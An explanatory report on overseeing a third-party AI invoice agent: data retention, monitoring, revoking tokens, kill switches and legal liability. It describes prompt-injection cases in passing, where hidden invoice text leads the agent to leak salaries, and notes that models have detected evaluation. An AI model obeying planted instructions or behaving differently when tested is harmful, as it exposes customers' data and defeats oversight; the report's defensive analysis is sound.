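| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and replies, for at least 30 days | Anthropic's software, and approved staff after a flag |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (announced) | Records in the publisher's cloud storage | Anthropic's software; the alert goes to the publisher |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | A sample of flagged prompts and replies | Microsoft, unless it has approved an exemption |
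| Amazon Bedrock, review mode | Prompts and replies | Amazon; the model's developer can't review them |

Zero data retention appeals to companies with secrets to protect, but it makes misuse harder to detect. A system that checks each exchange alone and then discards it can miss misuse spread over many exchanges. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through.

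In June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models. It keeps prompts and replies for these models for 30 days, and by default its staff can't read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open content that software has flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic keeps flagged content for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

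OpenAI took a different approach in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across exchanges without giving OpenAI's staff the text. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of the fine print, explains the steps:

1. A safety classifier picks out an exchange, or a sampling rule selects it.
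2. The system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to storage that the account holder controls, where they must stay for 30 days.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.
4. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity. The account holder gets the full alert and can investigate.

Anthropic has since moved towards the same arrangement. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the account holder stores the data, Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of it, and the account holder receives the alerts. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and, in the meantime, to offer eligible companies zero data retention for their internal applications.

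Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate, so it isn't clear how much less either design detects because the provider's staff can't read the text. Microsoft does say that detection on its own service "may be less accurate" if an exemption rules out human review.

What a model provider keeps can depend as much on the feature a publisher uses as on the contract. OpenAI doesn't offer zero retention for its `/v1/agents` interface, which keeps stored material until someone deletes it. A publisher that builds on that interface can't truthfully promise its customers that the model provider keeps nothing.

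### The same model through another company's cloud

Publishers often reach a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the choice of service affects which company holds the data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon is the data processor (the company that handles data on the account holder's behalf) for Claude models on its Bedrock service. Anthropic is the data processor for Claude models on Microsoft's Foundry. Two publishers could therefore sell invoice agents built on the same Claude model, one through Bedrock and the other through Foundry, and a different company would hold each agent's prompts.

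These terms also change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that a publisher could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only if it let Amazon send prompts and replies to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. For earlier models, that data had stayed with Amazon. AWS now labels the sharing mode "legacy" and describes another in which Amazon's staff do any review and the model's developer receives no data. A customer that recorded the invoice agent's data terms in June would now have an outdated description.

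The invoice agent's customer isn't a party to any of these contracts. If Anthropic's software flagged a stolen credential in the agent's traffic, the alert would go to the publisher, and the customer would learn of it only if the publisher passed it on. Anthropic is working to extend its safeguards to products that other companies build on Claude. Until it does, the customer should ask the publisher to name every provider in the chain, state what data each one keeps, and promise to forward alerts.

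Even a forwarded alert would cover only some dangers. Anthropic says its software looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. But a £240 payment to a cleaning firm's false bank account looks like ordinary bookkeeping. Detecting it requires the customer's supplier records and someone who knows which changes are suspicious.

### Why approval before launch isn't enough

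After an agent passes its review, the publisher can keep the model version, prompts and tools unchanged for a while, but the customer's business keeps changing. The customer might buy a German company whose invoices use a different tax rate and date order. A new clerk might start asking the agent to settle disputes with suppliers, a job nobody tested it on.

An agent that behaves well in tests before launch may not do so in live work. Rao and colleagues point out that these tests take place under controlled conditions and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated.

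Colon recommends that publishers define performance measures and known types of error before release, then keep measuring while the agent runs.

Every week, the publisher tests the agent on the same 50 old invoices, for which the correct results are known. A sudden drop in accuracy suggests that the model or a supporting system has changed. The test won't reveal a problem with German invoices unless someone adds some to the set.

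**Review of samples.** A clerk picks ten completed invoices at random each day and checks them against the original documents. Random choice matters, because a clerk who checks only the large or odd ones learns little about the rest. If the agent got 1% of invoices wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 300 sampled invoices are all correct, that is reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Collecting the sample takes 30 working days, during which the agent processes 6,000 invoices. At a 1% error rate, 60 of those would be wrong. Sampling works well for measuring common errors but is likely to miss a rare, disastrous one.

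**Alerts on unusual behaviour.** Software compares each task with the agent's normal pattern. Colon suggests looking for unexpected tools, unusual routes to data and too many actions. If the agent normally opens between 3 and 12 emails for an invoice, a task in which it opens 60 should be checked. The customer's logs can show this even when a thief is using the token. The publisher's logs can show that the model keeps requesting a forbidden tool. Colon advises feeding the publisher's signals into the customer's existing security system, which would otherwise miss what the agent does.

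Monitors usually raise alerts after the agent has acted, unless they sit at an enforcement point and can block the action. A careful attack may also look normal. For example, an agent that emails one competitor's price to a supplier has opened a few messages and sent one, as it does in its routine work.

All of these methods depend on someone knowing the right answer. Rao and colleagues cite work by Dolin and others, who found that correct answers for live data are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". If the invoice agent pays a duplicate bill, the customer may not find out for months, until it reconciles its accounts with the supplier's. By then the model provider has probably deleted its copy of the prompt, and the publisher may have too.

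### A thousand false alarms a day

A publisher with 40 customers, each sending 200 invoices a day, handles 8,000 invoices. At 12 or 13 recorded actions per invoice, that comes to about 100,000 actions a day. Suppose 10 of them are harmful, and the publisher's monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

harmful actions caught: 10 × 0.90 = 9

harmless actions flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

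share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would have to read about 112 alerts to find one harmful action. At five minutes each, 1,009 alerts would take 84 hours to read, which is a full working day for ten or eleven people. They would still miss one harmful action a day because the monitor would not flag it.

Most alerts are false because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, not because the monitor is especially bad. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would find one more harmful action but wouldn't reduce the 1,000 false alarms. At a 90% catch rate, half the alerts would be real only if the monitor flagged just 9 of the 99,990 harmless actions, or about one in 11,000.

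A second, slower check on the flagged actions can help. If it also catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it passes on about 8 of the 9 harmful actions and 10 of the 1,000 false alarms. A person could easily read those 18 alerts. But on most days the second check would miss an attack that the first monitor caught. The two checks' mistakes are also unlikely to be fully independent if both read the same text, because an invoice that gets past one model may well get past another. The second check will do better if it uses different evidence, such as the customer's list of known bank accounts.

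If the publisher sends each customer its own alerts, an average customer gets about 25 a day, but a real one only every four or five days. A finance team that finds nothing wrong in the first hundred will probably stop reading carefully, much as the testers of Claude Code approved more dangerous commands late in a session. If the publisher reads the alerts for everyone, its staff can learn from patterns across 40 customers, but they can't tell whether an unusual payment was one the customer wanted.

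### How well companies can see their agents

Rao and colleagues' report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026, is the fullest official account of these difficulties. The institute held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the comments and excerpts by topic.

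Several of the findings apply directly to an agent that spans two companies. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and often didn't know what to measure or what to do when something looked wrong. They also had trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many computers. According to the literature, communication delays also make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. Another paper in the review says that "developers, hosts and providers have only partial information" after deployment.

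Participants also said that full monitoring is expensive, especially for long agent tasks, and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. One said that nobody will build monitoring until customers want it, because customers otherwise have no reason to pay for the extra feature. This suggests that the invoice agent's publisher will store task numbers and forward alerts mainly if buyers insist on it before signing.

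The report collects expert opinions gathered in the spring of 2025, when far fewer companies used agents. It shows what practitioners found hard, but not what share of companies can list all their agents or trace one task from start to finish. Microsoft's count of more than 50 million agents registered in Agent 365 doesn't show this either, because it excludes unregistered agents.

Microsoft sells a partial remedy, Agent 365. It announced in May that the product would find unregistered agents on employees' Windows computers, starting with OpenClaw, and list agents that a customer runs on Amazon's and Google's clouds. The product would also map each local agent to the accounts it uses and the cloud resources those accounts can reach. This helps when an agent misbehaves, but a list of agents doesn't show why the publisher's model chose to pay £3,600.

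### Sharing records without exposing everything

If every company recorded an agent's steps in a common trace format, software could join their logs automatically. The basic parts exist. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a header that passes the IDs of the task and the preceding step from one system to the next. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the data in these records.

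A publisher could then share an outline of each task and withhold the text, including its prompts. For the chairs, the outline might give the task number, the times, the model and prompt versions, the tools called, the records opened and the result of each rule check. The finance director would learn that the agent read a particular email before changing the total, and could open that email in the customer's own mailbox.

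One objection is that an outline can still reveal too much. Rao and colleagues cite Chan and others, who warn that even if an identifier contains no information about a user, the times and details attached to it could help an outsider work out who the user was. A format also can't ensure that a publisher fills in the fields honestly, or at all. And a customer may have good reason to discard numbers from outside, since an attacker could send false ones to make its logs confusing.

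A digital fingerprint could solve part of the honesty problem. When the task ends, the publisher computes a short code from the full trace and sends it to the customer. Changing a single character of the trace would change the code, so if the publisher later has to show the trace in a dispute, the customer can check that nobody has edited it. The code can't show that the trace was accurate or complete when the publisher first wrote it.

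OpenAI's and Anthropic's new services store records separately from the software that searches them. The publisher could do the same by writing the invoice agent's traces to storage in the customer's tenant. The customer would then decide how long to keep the traces, and an intruder in the publisher's systems would find fewer old invoices to steal.

The customer would also have to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A bank can do that, but a company with 30 employees probably can't. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia considers OpenAI's design workable but hard to verify from outside, and warns that it detects abuse without giving a company the complete record it would need for an investigation. A publisher may also refuse to put its prompts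 in a customer's storage unless it can encrypt them under its own key.

**Outside auditors.** An auditor under a duty of confidentiality could read both companies' records and report only the conclusions. The publisher could commission one audit for all 40 customers instead of answering 40 sets of questions. This would also address a workshop participant's doubt about trusting a company to monitor its own compliance.

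The value of an audit depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. An auditor who gets only the publisher's summaries may be in much the same position as that team.

Reading a sample of traces wouldn't be enough either. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the false-alarm example, an auditor who reads 1,000 actions chosen at random has a poor chance of seeing even one:

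1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

The auditor would learn more by planting false invoices, as the customer can to test its clerks. The auditor would then see how many false invoices the monitor flagged, which company received each alert, and whether anyone read it.

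## Who can stop the agent, and how quickly?

At 9:10 a.m., a monitor flags the invoice agent for opening emails unrelated to invoices. The publisher, the customer and the platform operator can each stop the agent, but each method leaves something running.

| Switch | Who holds it | What it stops | What it leaves running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the service | Publisher | The agent's next step, for one customer or all | Every account, grant and token, so a thief can carry on |
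| Disable the blueprint in all tenants | Publisher | New tokens for its agents at all 40 customers | Tokens already issued |
| Withdraw consent | Customer | New tokens with that permission | Tokens already issued; permissions from other grants |
| Disable one agent identity | Customer | New tokens for that agent | Tokens already issued; other agents from the same blueprint |
| Disable the blueprint principal | Customer | New tokens for all of that publisher's agents in the tenant | Tokens already issued; access that doesn't go through Entra |
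| Disable the integration | Platform operator | The publisher's connection to every customer on that platform | Connections to other platforms |

None of these removes the copies of data that the publisher already holds.

The customer can also block every agent in its tenant, whoever made it. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* gives three policies for this, covering agents that act as themselves, agents' user accounts, and people who sign in to agents. The customer needs the third because a policy for agent identities doesn't apply when the invoice agent works on a clerk's behalf. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, these policies don't cover an agent that uses an API key (a fixed password for software), because its requests never go through Entra.

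Microsoft gives inconsistent accounts of how quickly disabling an agent takes effect. Simons (2025), in *Surfing the AI Wave* on Microsoft's blog, wrote that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents". But Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration*, which describes the equivalent switch for ordinary applications, says that existing tokens stay valid until they expire. Customers should plan for the possibility that a disabled agent may keep its access until then.

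### Fifty minutes after the withdrawal

Suppose the publisher's software obtained a 60-minute access token for the mail service at 9:00, and the customer's administrator withdraws consent at 9:10.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 9:00 | Entra issues a token that is valid until 10:00 |
| 9:10 | The administrator withdraws consent |
| 9:11 | The agent presents the token, and the mail service accepts it |
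| 9:55 | The publisher's software requests a new token, and Entra refuses |
| 10:00 | The token expires, and the mail service rejects it |
| 10:05 | The control software is still working on invoices it fetched earlier |
| 15:00 | The bank sends a payment that the agent released at 9:08 |

60 − 10 = 50 minutes of access after the withdrawal

An agent that handles 200 invoices an hour could read about 167 more in 50 minutes. It also needs a separate token for each service. A token it obtained for the accounting system at 9:08 would work until 10:08.

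The mail service accepts the token at 9:11 because it doesn't check with Entra. It checks only the permissions, expiry time and Entra signature in the token itself. OAuth has a standard way for a service to check whether a token is still valid, but Entra doesn't support it. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), Microsoft's reason is that an extra query with every request would add too much overhead.

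Tokens with shorter lifetimes reduce the delay. With the ten-minute tokens that Compass Security received for an agent identity, the customer would wait at most ten minutes. But Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes for users' tokens and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk.

If nobody withdraws the grant, the larger danger is that access keeps being renewed. In November 2025, attackers used old tokens to read Salesforce data belonging to customers of Gainsight, which sells software for managing client relationships. Prem Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, reports that the 285 tokens in the attackers' file dated from October 2017 to August 2023. Some still worked because nobody had replaced or revoked them.

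Other delays occur because services use copies of the customer's settings. Microsoft says a change to an access policy or a group's membership can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange, its email system. If the agent gets its mailbox access through a group, removing it from the group may not stop it immediately. None of the switches cancels a password that an intruder has already found in the mailbox.

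### Services that re-check access

Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation can end access before a token expires. When an administrator disables an account, for example, Entra notifies participating services, which then reject the account's tokens. The design follows part of the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard for sending security events between systems.

Insinuator timed how quickly services cut off users' accounts. SharePoint and Teams usually did so within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Insinuator measured each combination of service and event only three times, so these figures are rough. If Exchange treated the invoice agent the same way, the agent would lose access to the mailbox by about 9:15 instead of 10:00.

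Microsoft's list of events that trigger the notice includes disabling an account but not withdrawing consent. A customer who needs to stop the agent quickly should therefore disable its account first and withdraw consent afterwards.

Insinuator found that only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services it could check, about 4.5%, support tokens that a service can cancel early. Even at those services, the software requesting a token chooses whether to ask for this kind, so a thief with a stolen refresh token can ask for the ordinary kind. Cancellable tokens can also last up to 28 hours, although only 7 of the 33 services issued such long ones. If a theft triggers none of the listed events, the thief may have more time than with an ordinary token.

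The limits are even tighter for accounts that represent software. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* restricts the feature to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the main programming interface for Microsoft 365 data. The feature supports line-of-business applications, which a company typically runs for itself, but only if their developers opt in. An outside publisher's invoice agent doesn't fit that description. Microsoft's guidance on agents mentions continuous evaluation as a trigger for a new policy check but doesn't list the services that would act on one.

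A customer with evidence of misuse can also end access early by marking the application as compromised, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). This too works only if the application's tokens are cancellable. In an undated test, michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* found that a token kept working for almost a day after the tester deleted the application's account, contrary to Microsoft's documentation.

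An accounting service outside Microsoft can't join the scheme, because Microsoft offers no public interface for it. The Shared Signals Framework could in principle carry a warning from the customer's identity provider to that service, but only if both supported it and the service cancelled its own tokens when the warning arrived. The customer can measure the delay by disabling a test agent and timing how long the agent can still open a test mailbox and write a test draft.

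### Stopping without making things worse

Colon advises publishers to build in ways to pause, constrain or revoke an agent "without destabilizing the broader system or customer environment". Colon doesn't give a procedure, and the right first step depends on what caused the problem.

If someone has stolen a token, the customer should cut off access immediately, because pausing the publisher's software doesn't stop the thief from using the token. If the agent is misbehaving, a pause is usually safer. Cutting off access halfway through a job could leave a payment draft in the accounting system but no record that the agent has handled the invoice, so the next run would draft the payment again.

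The control software checks a stop setting before every write so that it can pause cleanly. When the setting is on, it finishes any write that has already begun, records the result and doesn't start another.

The customer should then disable the agent's accounts rather than delete them. Microsoft says disabling leaves everything in the directory, while a deletion becomes permanent after 30 days. The publisher should also copy the traces before its normal deletion schedule removes them. Gainsight's logs went back one year, so its investigators couldn't establish where tokens at least two years old had leaked from.

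Say the cause was a new model version that had misread amounts since 9:00. By 9:10 the agent would have handled about 33 invoices, and the task numbers in the traces would show everything it wrote. The customer's staff could then work through the list from their own accounts:

- They delete the wrong drafts, after checking that a clerk hasn't already corrected them.
- They restore any supplier details that the agent changed.
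- They ask the bank or the supplier to return a wrong payment, and record the refund as a new entry so that the accounts show both transfers.
- They send a correction for any wrong email.

While the agent is stopped, the customer still has bills to pay. Processing 200 invoices by hand at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, a full day's work for two clerks. The customer can manage that for a day or two if it still has clerks who know how to do it. Invoices they don't process can wait in the mailbox until the agent restarts, and the idempotency keys described earlier should keep it from saving any draft twice.

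Restarting can be slow as well. After an administrator re-enables a user account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it and Exchange takes 35 to 40. Restarting may also require another person. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an agent's sponsor, the employee responsible for it, can disable the agent but needs an owner or administrator to turn it back on.

### One customer or all forty

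If planted text in one supplier's email has misled the agent, the publisher needs to stop it only for the customer that received the email. If someone has stolen the blueprint's credential, every customer is at risk, so the publisher should stop all the agents, even though that delays 8,000 invoices a day.

The publisher's administrators could also choose the wide switch by accident. In its instructions, Microsoft now calls it "Disable in all tenants" and warns that agents in other tenants may fail. A publisher could limit such a halt by using several blueprints, each with its own credential and serving a few customers. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes another partial measure, in which administrators revoke only one type of credential.

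Platform operators have cut off a vendor's access for all customers at once. Salesforce disabled Drift's connection for every customer on 28 August 2025, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025). About 15 hours later, it disconnected all of Salesloft's other products. Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft’s Drift Data Breach* describes Salesloft working to restore hundreds of disrupted integrations while customers asked for support. After the Gainsight thefts, one of Gainsight's products lost its Salesforce connection for almost three months, according to Pingoru's *Gainsight PX incident* (2025), although Gainsight expected to replay the missed events once the connection was restored.

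### When the contract ends

Cancelling a subscription doesn't necessarily end the agent's access. Microsoft's marketplace records what the customer has bought, but the publisher's software has to enforce it. Colon warns that some customers can't confidently revoke access. The invoice agent's customer could do it in this order:

1. Export the traces and records it may need for an audit or a dispute.
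2. Withdraw the grants, then delete the agent identities and the blueprint principal. If the blueprint principal stays, it may still be able to create new agents.
3. Search for leftover user accounts that belonged to agents.
4. Cancel access outside Entra, such as API keys, AWS roles and permissions passed to suppliers' agents.
5. Have the publisher delete its search index, the agent's memory, the logs and the backups, and state when the model provider's copies expire.

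The third step is necessary because Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself. One Microsoft page says agents' user accounts remain after the agent is deleted. They can't authenticate, but they don't appear as disabled or deleted, and someone has to remove them manually. Microsoft's article on deletion says Entra removes them automatically when the customer deletes the blueprint or its principal, though this can take hours or days. Microsoft also tells administrators to delete manually any accounts the automatic cleanup misses. Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) dates the deletion article to May 2026, so the first page may be out of date.

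A forgotten agent identity is more dangerous than an account that can't authenticate, because the publisher's credential still works for it. Microsoft is previewing a policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. An administrator has to turn the policy on, and an intruder who used the agent regularly would presumably keep it from counting as inactive.

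The customer can't inspect the publisher's systems to confirm the fifth step, but it can ask the publisher to search again for the invented project name from the earlier test invoice. That search would at least reveal a careless deletion.

### Stopping an agent without asking

Publishers, platform operators and customers have different interests in who may halt an agent in a customer's business without asking first.

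The argument for letting a platform operator stop an agent is that the operator can act quickly and see activity across many customers. In the Gainsight case, Salesforce noticed requests that used Gainsight's tokens but didn't come from Gainsight's systems. Gainsight's own logs showed no intruder. Salesforce revoked every token for the integration, and Parameswaran, whose company lost its connection, called this "the appropriate response". Gainsight needed Salesforce's cooperation to reconnect, so it had a reason to be polite, but the judgment holds up because asking each customer's administrator first would have given the attackers more time.

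The customer bears the consequences of a halt it didn't choose. Suppliers go unpaid, and the halt does as much damage after a false alarm as after a real one. A platform operator may also sell agents that compete with the publisher's, which gives it a motive to be quick to halt the publisher's agents. None of the cases here shows an operator abusing that power.

Gainsight, the publisher, and Salesforce, the platform operator, have already argued over a milder version of this and settled it between themselves, though it concerned access to customers' data. Salesforce connections had begun to require reauthorization about every 30 days, which would have cut off any customer that forgot. Gainsight announced that the requirement had been dropped after "technical and executive-level discussions", because its software already replaced its tokens automatically.

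If a credential is stolen, the publisher or platform operator should stop the agent immediately and explain afterwards, because a delay exposes every customer. If the only evidence is a few odd payments at one customer, that customer should decide, since only its staff know whether they wanted the payments. The publisher could hold the agent's writes for an hour while it phones the customer's finance team, but only if the contract allows the hold and lists a staffed phone number.

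## Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

Stopping the invoice agent limits the damage, but it doesn't settle who pays for it. Cloud companies have long handled a simpler version of this problem with a shared-responsibility model. Amazon, for example, secures its data centres and the software that runs them, while each customer secures what it puts there. Colon applies the same idea to agents, with the publisher building the controls and the customer configuring and operating them.

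Dividing responsibility between the publisher and the customer works well when their jobs are separate. For example, if a thief guesses a weak password, the customer is responsible for having chosen it. But an agent's behaviour depends on both the publisher's model and prompts and the customer's permissions and data, so one failure can involve both companies.

### A split payment and a salary leak

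Suppose the publisher moves all 40 customers to a new model that sometimes splits one invoice into two payments, as in the earlier example. One customer requires a second approver for any payment above £5,000. A shopfitter bills that customer £6,000 for shelving it never delivered, and the agent drafts two payments of £3,000. Because each is below the limit, a clerk releases both without a second approver. The finance director, who would have been that approver, knew the shelves hadn't arrived.

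Both companies did the jobs that Colon gives them. The publisher built a working payment limit, and the customer set it. Colon also expects publishers to repeat their evaluations as models change, and to notify customers "as appropriate" when the evidence no longer supports a use they advertised. A publisher that skipped its tests would have broken that advice, but one that ran them without thinking to test for split payments would not. Colon doesn't say who bears the £6,000 in either case.

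The other failure starts with the customer. Its administrator approves a permission to read mail and doesn't limit it to certain mailboxes, so the agent can open all 300. Months later, hidden text in an invoice makes the agent search for salaries and email 25 employees' pay details to an outsider.

Under Colon's division, this looks like the customer's fault, because permissions are part of configuration, which is the customer's responsibility. But the publisher's setup page requested the broad permission, and its software ran without checking whether anyone had narrowed it. The publisher's agent also followed the instructions in the planted text.

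A common principle in the economics of law assigns a loss to whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. For the split payment, that is the publisher, since one test would have protected 40 customers. The salary leak is harder to assign, because the customer could have narrowed the permission in a few minutes and the publisher could have made its setup page reject unrestricted permissions. The customer should probably bear most of the loss if the publisher gave a clear warning, and the publisher should if the warning was on page 30 of a manual.

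### What the EU AI Act asks of each company

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and a deployer is a company that uses the system in its work. The invoice agent's publisher is therefore the provider, and its customer is the deployer. The company that developed the model has separate duties. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if people there use the output.

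Most of the demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas where a stand-alone system can be high-risk. Many business tasks, such as matching suppliers' invoices to purchase orders or sorting support requests, aren't on the list. Even in a listed area, a system that only does a narrow procedural task can be exempt if it doesn't profile people. The boundary is still uncertain in places, and in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss, the European Commission had only draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

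A customer can become a provider in three ways: by putting its own name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying one, or by giving an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, if the finance director has the invoice agent rank the clerks by how many mistakes they make and uses the ranking in their appraisals, the customer takes on the provider's duties for that use, because evaluating workers is high-risk. The publisher must then help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it can do in its terms. The customer can then be left with a provider's duties but without the documents it needs to meet them.

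For a high-risk system, the main duties after launch are:

| Duty | Provider (publisher) | Deployer (customer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses data on how the system performs throughout its life | Follows the instructions, assigns trained people to oversee the system, and watches how it operates |
| Logs | Keeps those under its control for at least six months | Keeps those under its control for at least six months |
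| A newly discovered risk | Corrects, withdraws or disables the system, and informs deployers | Suspends use and informs the provider and the authority |
| A serious incident | Reports to the authority within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner for the gravest cases | Informs the provider immediately, then the authority |

A serious incident means a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A £6,000 overpayment would almost certainly not qualify, even if the invoice agent were high-risk.

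None of the duties in the table applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them shortly before they were due to begin. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the ones in December 2026.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
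| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or of children; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products such as machinery |

The transparency duties affect ordinary business agents. If the invoice agent emails a person at the furniture supplier, the publisher must design it so that the person learns they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Staufer and colleagues found at the end of 2025, however, that business platforms generally left this disclosure to their customers.

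The AI Act has no rules on who compensates the customer. A separate EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company couldn't use it to recover £6,000.

### Who reports a data breach, and when

The salary leak falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The GDPR covers personal data, which includes employees' pay and a self-employed cleaner's bank details but not a large company's account number. Britain has kept nearly the same rules.

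The controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data for the controller and may act only on the controller's documented instructions. The customer is normally the controller, and the publisher is its processor. The model provider is then usually a further processor, which the publisher may bring in only with the customer's authorisation.

After a breach, the processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours. The controller must tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay.

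In the salary leak, the deadlines might work out like this:

1. On Monday at 9:00, the publisher's monitor reveals the leak.
2. On Tuesday at 15:00, after 30 hours of investigation, the publisher tells the customer. European regulators generally treat the customer as aware from this point.
3. By Friday at 15:00, the customer must notify the authority. It should tell the 25 employees as soon as it can.

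30 + 72 = 102 hours between the publisher's discovery and the customer's deadline

If the customer had found the leak in its own logs on Monday, its 72 hours would have started then. If the model provider had found it, the warning would have had to go through the publisher before reaching the customer. If a thief stole the credential used by all 40 customers' agents, the publisher would have to warn all 40 customers, and each would have to assess its own breach.

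The European Commission has proposed giving controllers 96 hours to report a personal data breach and requiring a report only when the risk is high. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect, so companies should plan for the current 72-hour deadline.

Under the GDPR, an employee harmed by the leak can claim compensation from either company if that company shares responsibility, and the company that pays can recover the other's share. A processor is liable only if it failed in its own duties, such as keeping data secure, or acted outside the controller's instructions.

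### When the agent picks the data

The distinction between controller and processor assumes that someone at the controller decided which data to use. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, lets a processor choose technical details such as which software to use. The controller has to decide what data to process, about whom, for how long, and who may see it.

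The invoice agent makes some of these choices while it works. For example, it may look for an email about chair prices and open one that mentions a colleague's illness. Nobody at the customer or the publisher chose that email, although the publisher wrote the prompt that made the search likely. The agent can't be the controller, because it isn't a person or an organisation.

A processor that determines the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing. One view is that the publisher remains a processor because the customer decided everything that matters when it told the agent to check invoices, just as a company that hires an outside bookkeeper doesn't list every document the bookkeeper may open. But "do whatever the task needs" is hardly an instruction, and a publisher whose agent searches freely through 300 mailboxes could be close to becoming a controller.

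The bookkeeper comparison fits a narrow agent better, as long as the instructions set real limits. The customer could write that the agent may search the accounts mailbox for messages from the supplier or about the order, and may not use health information. Searching the personnel mailbox would then breach those instructions, and the publisher might have to answer for it. If the publisher uses the emails to improve its product for other customers, it is a controller for that use because the purpose is its own.

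### Mobley v. Workday and vendors' liability in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, so courts are working out vendors' liability under older laws. In the best-known case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform, and every employer turned him down. The rejections often came within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

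Federal discrimination laws mainly bind employers, but they define an employer to include its agents. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, so the agent here would be Workday, not its software. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, which would make Workday their agent.

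The case has since grown. Maynard Nexsen reports that on 16 May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age-discrimination claim. In June 2026, it let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may rely on signs of disability such as gaps in employment, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary. Workday has argued that the age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally harm older people. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have read the law that way, while the district court handling the case took the opposite view in 2017. A higher court could still end the age claim.

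These rulings didn't decide whether Workday's software discriminated, whether Workday owes anyone money, or how a vendor and an employer should share a loss. They also didn't release the employers from their own duties. Their reasoning depends on how discrimination laws define an employer, so it doesn't directly apply to a customer that lost £6,000 on shelving. That dispute would normally depend on the contract.

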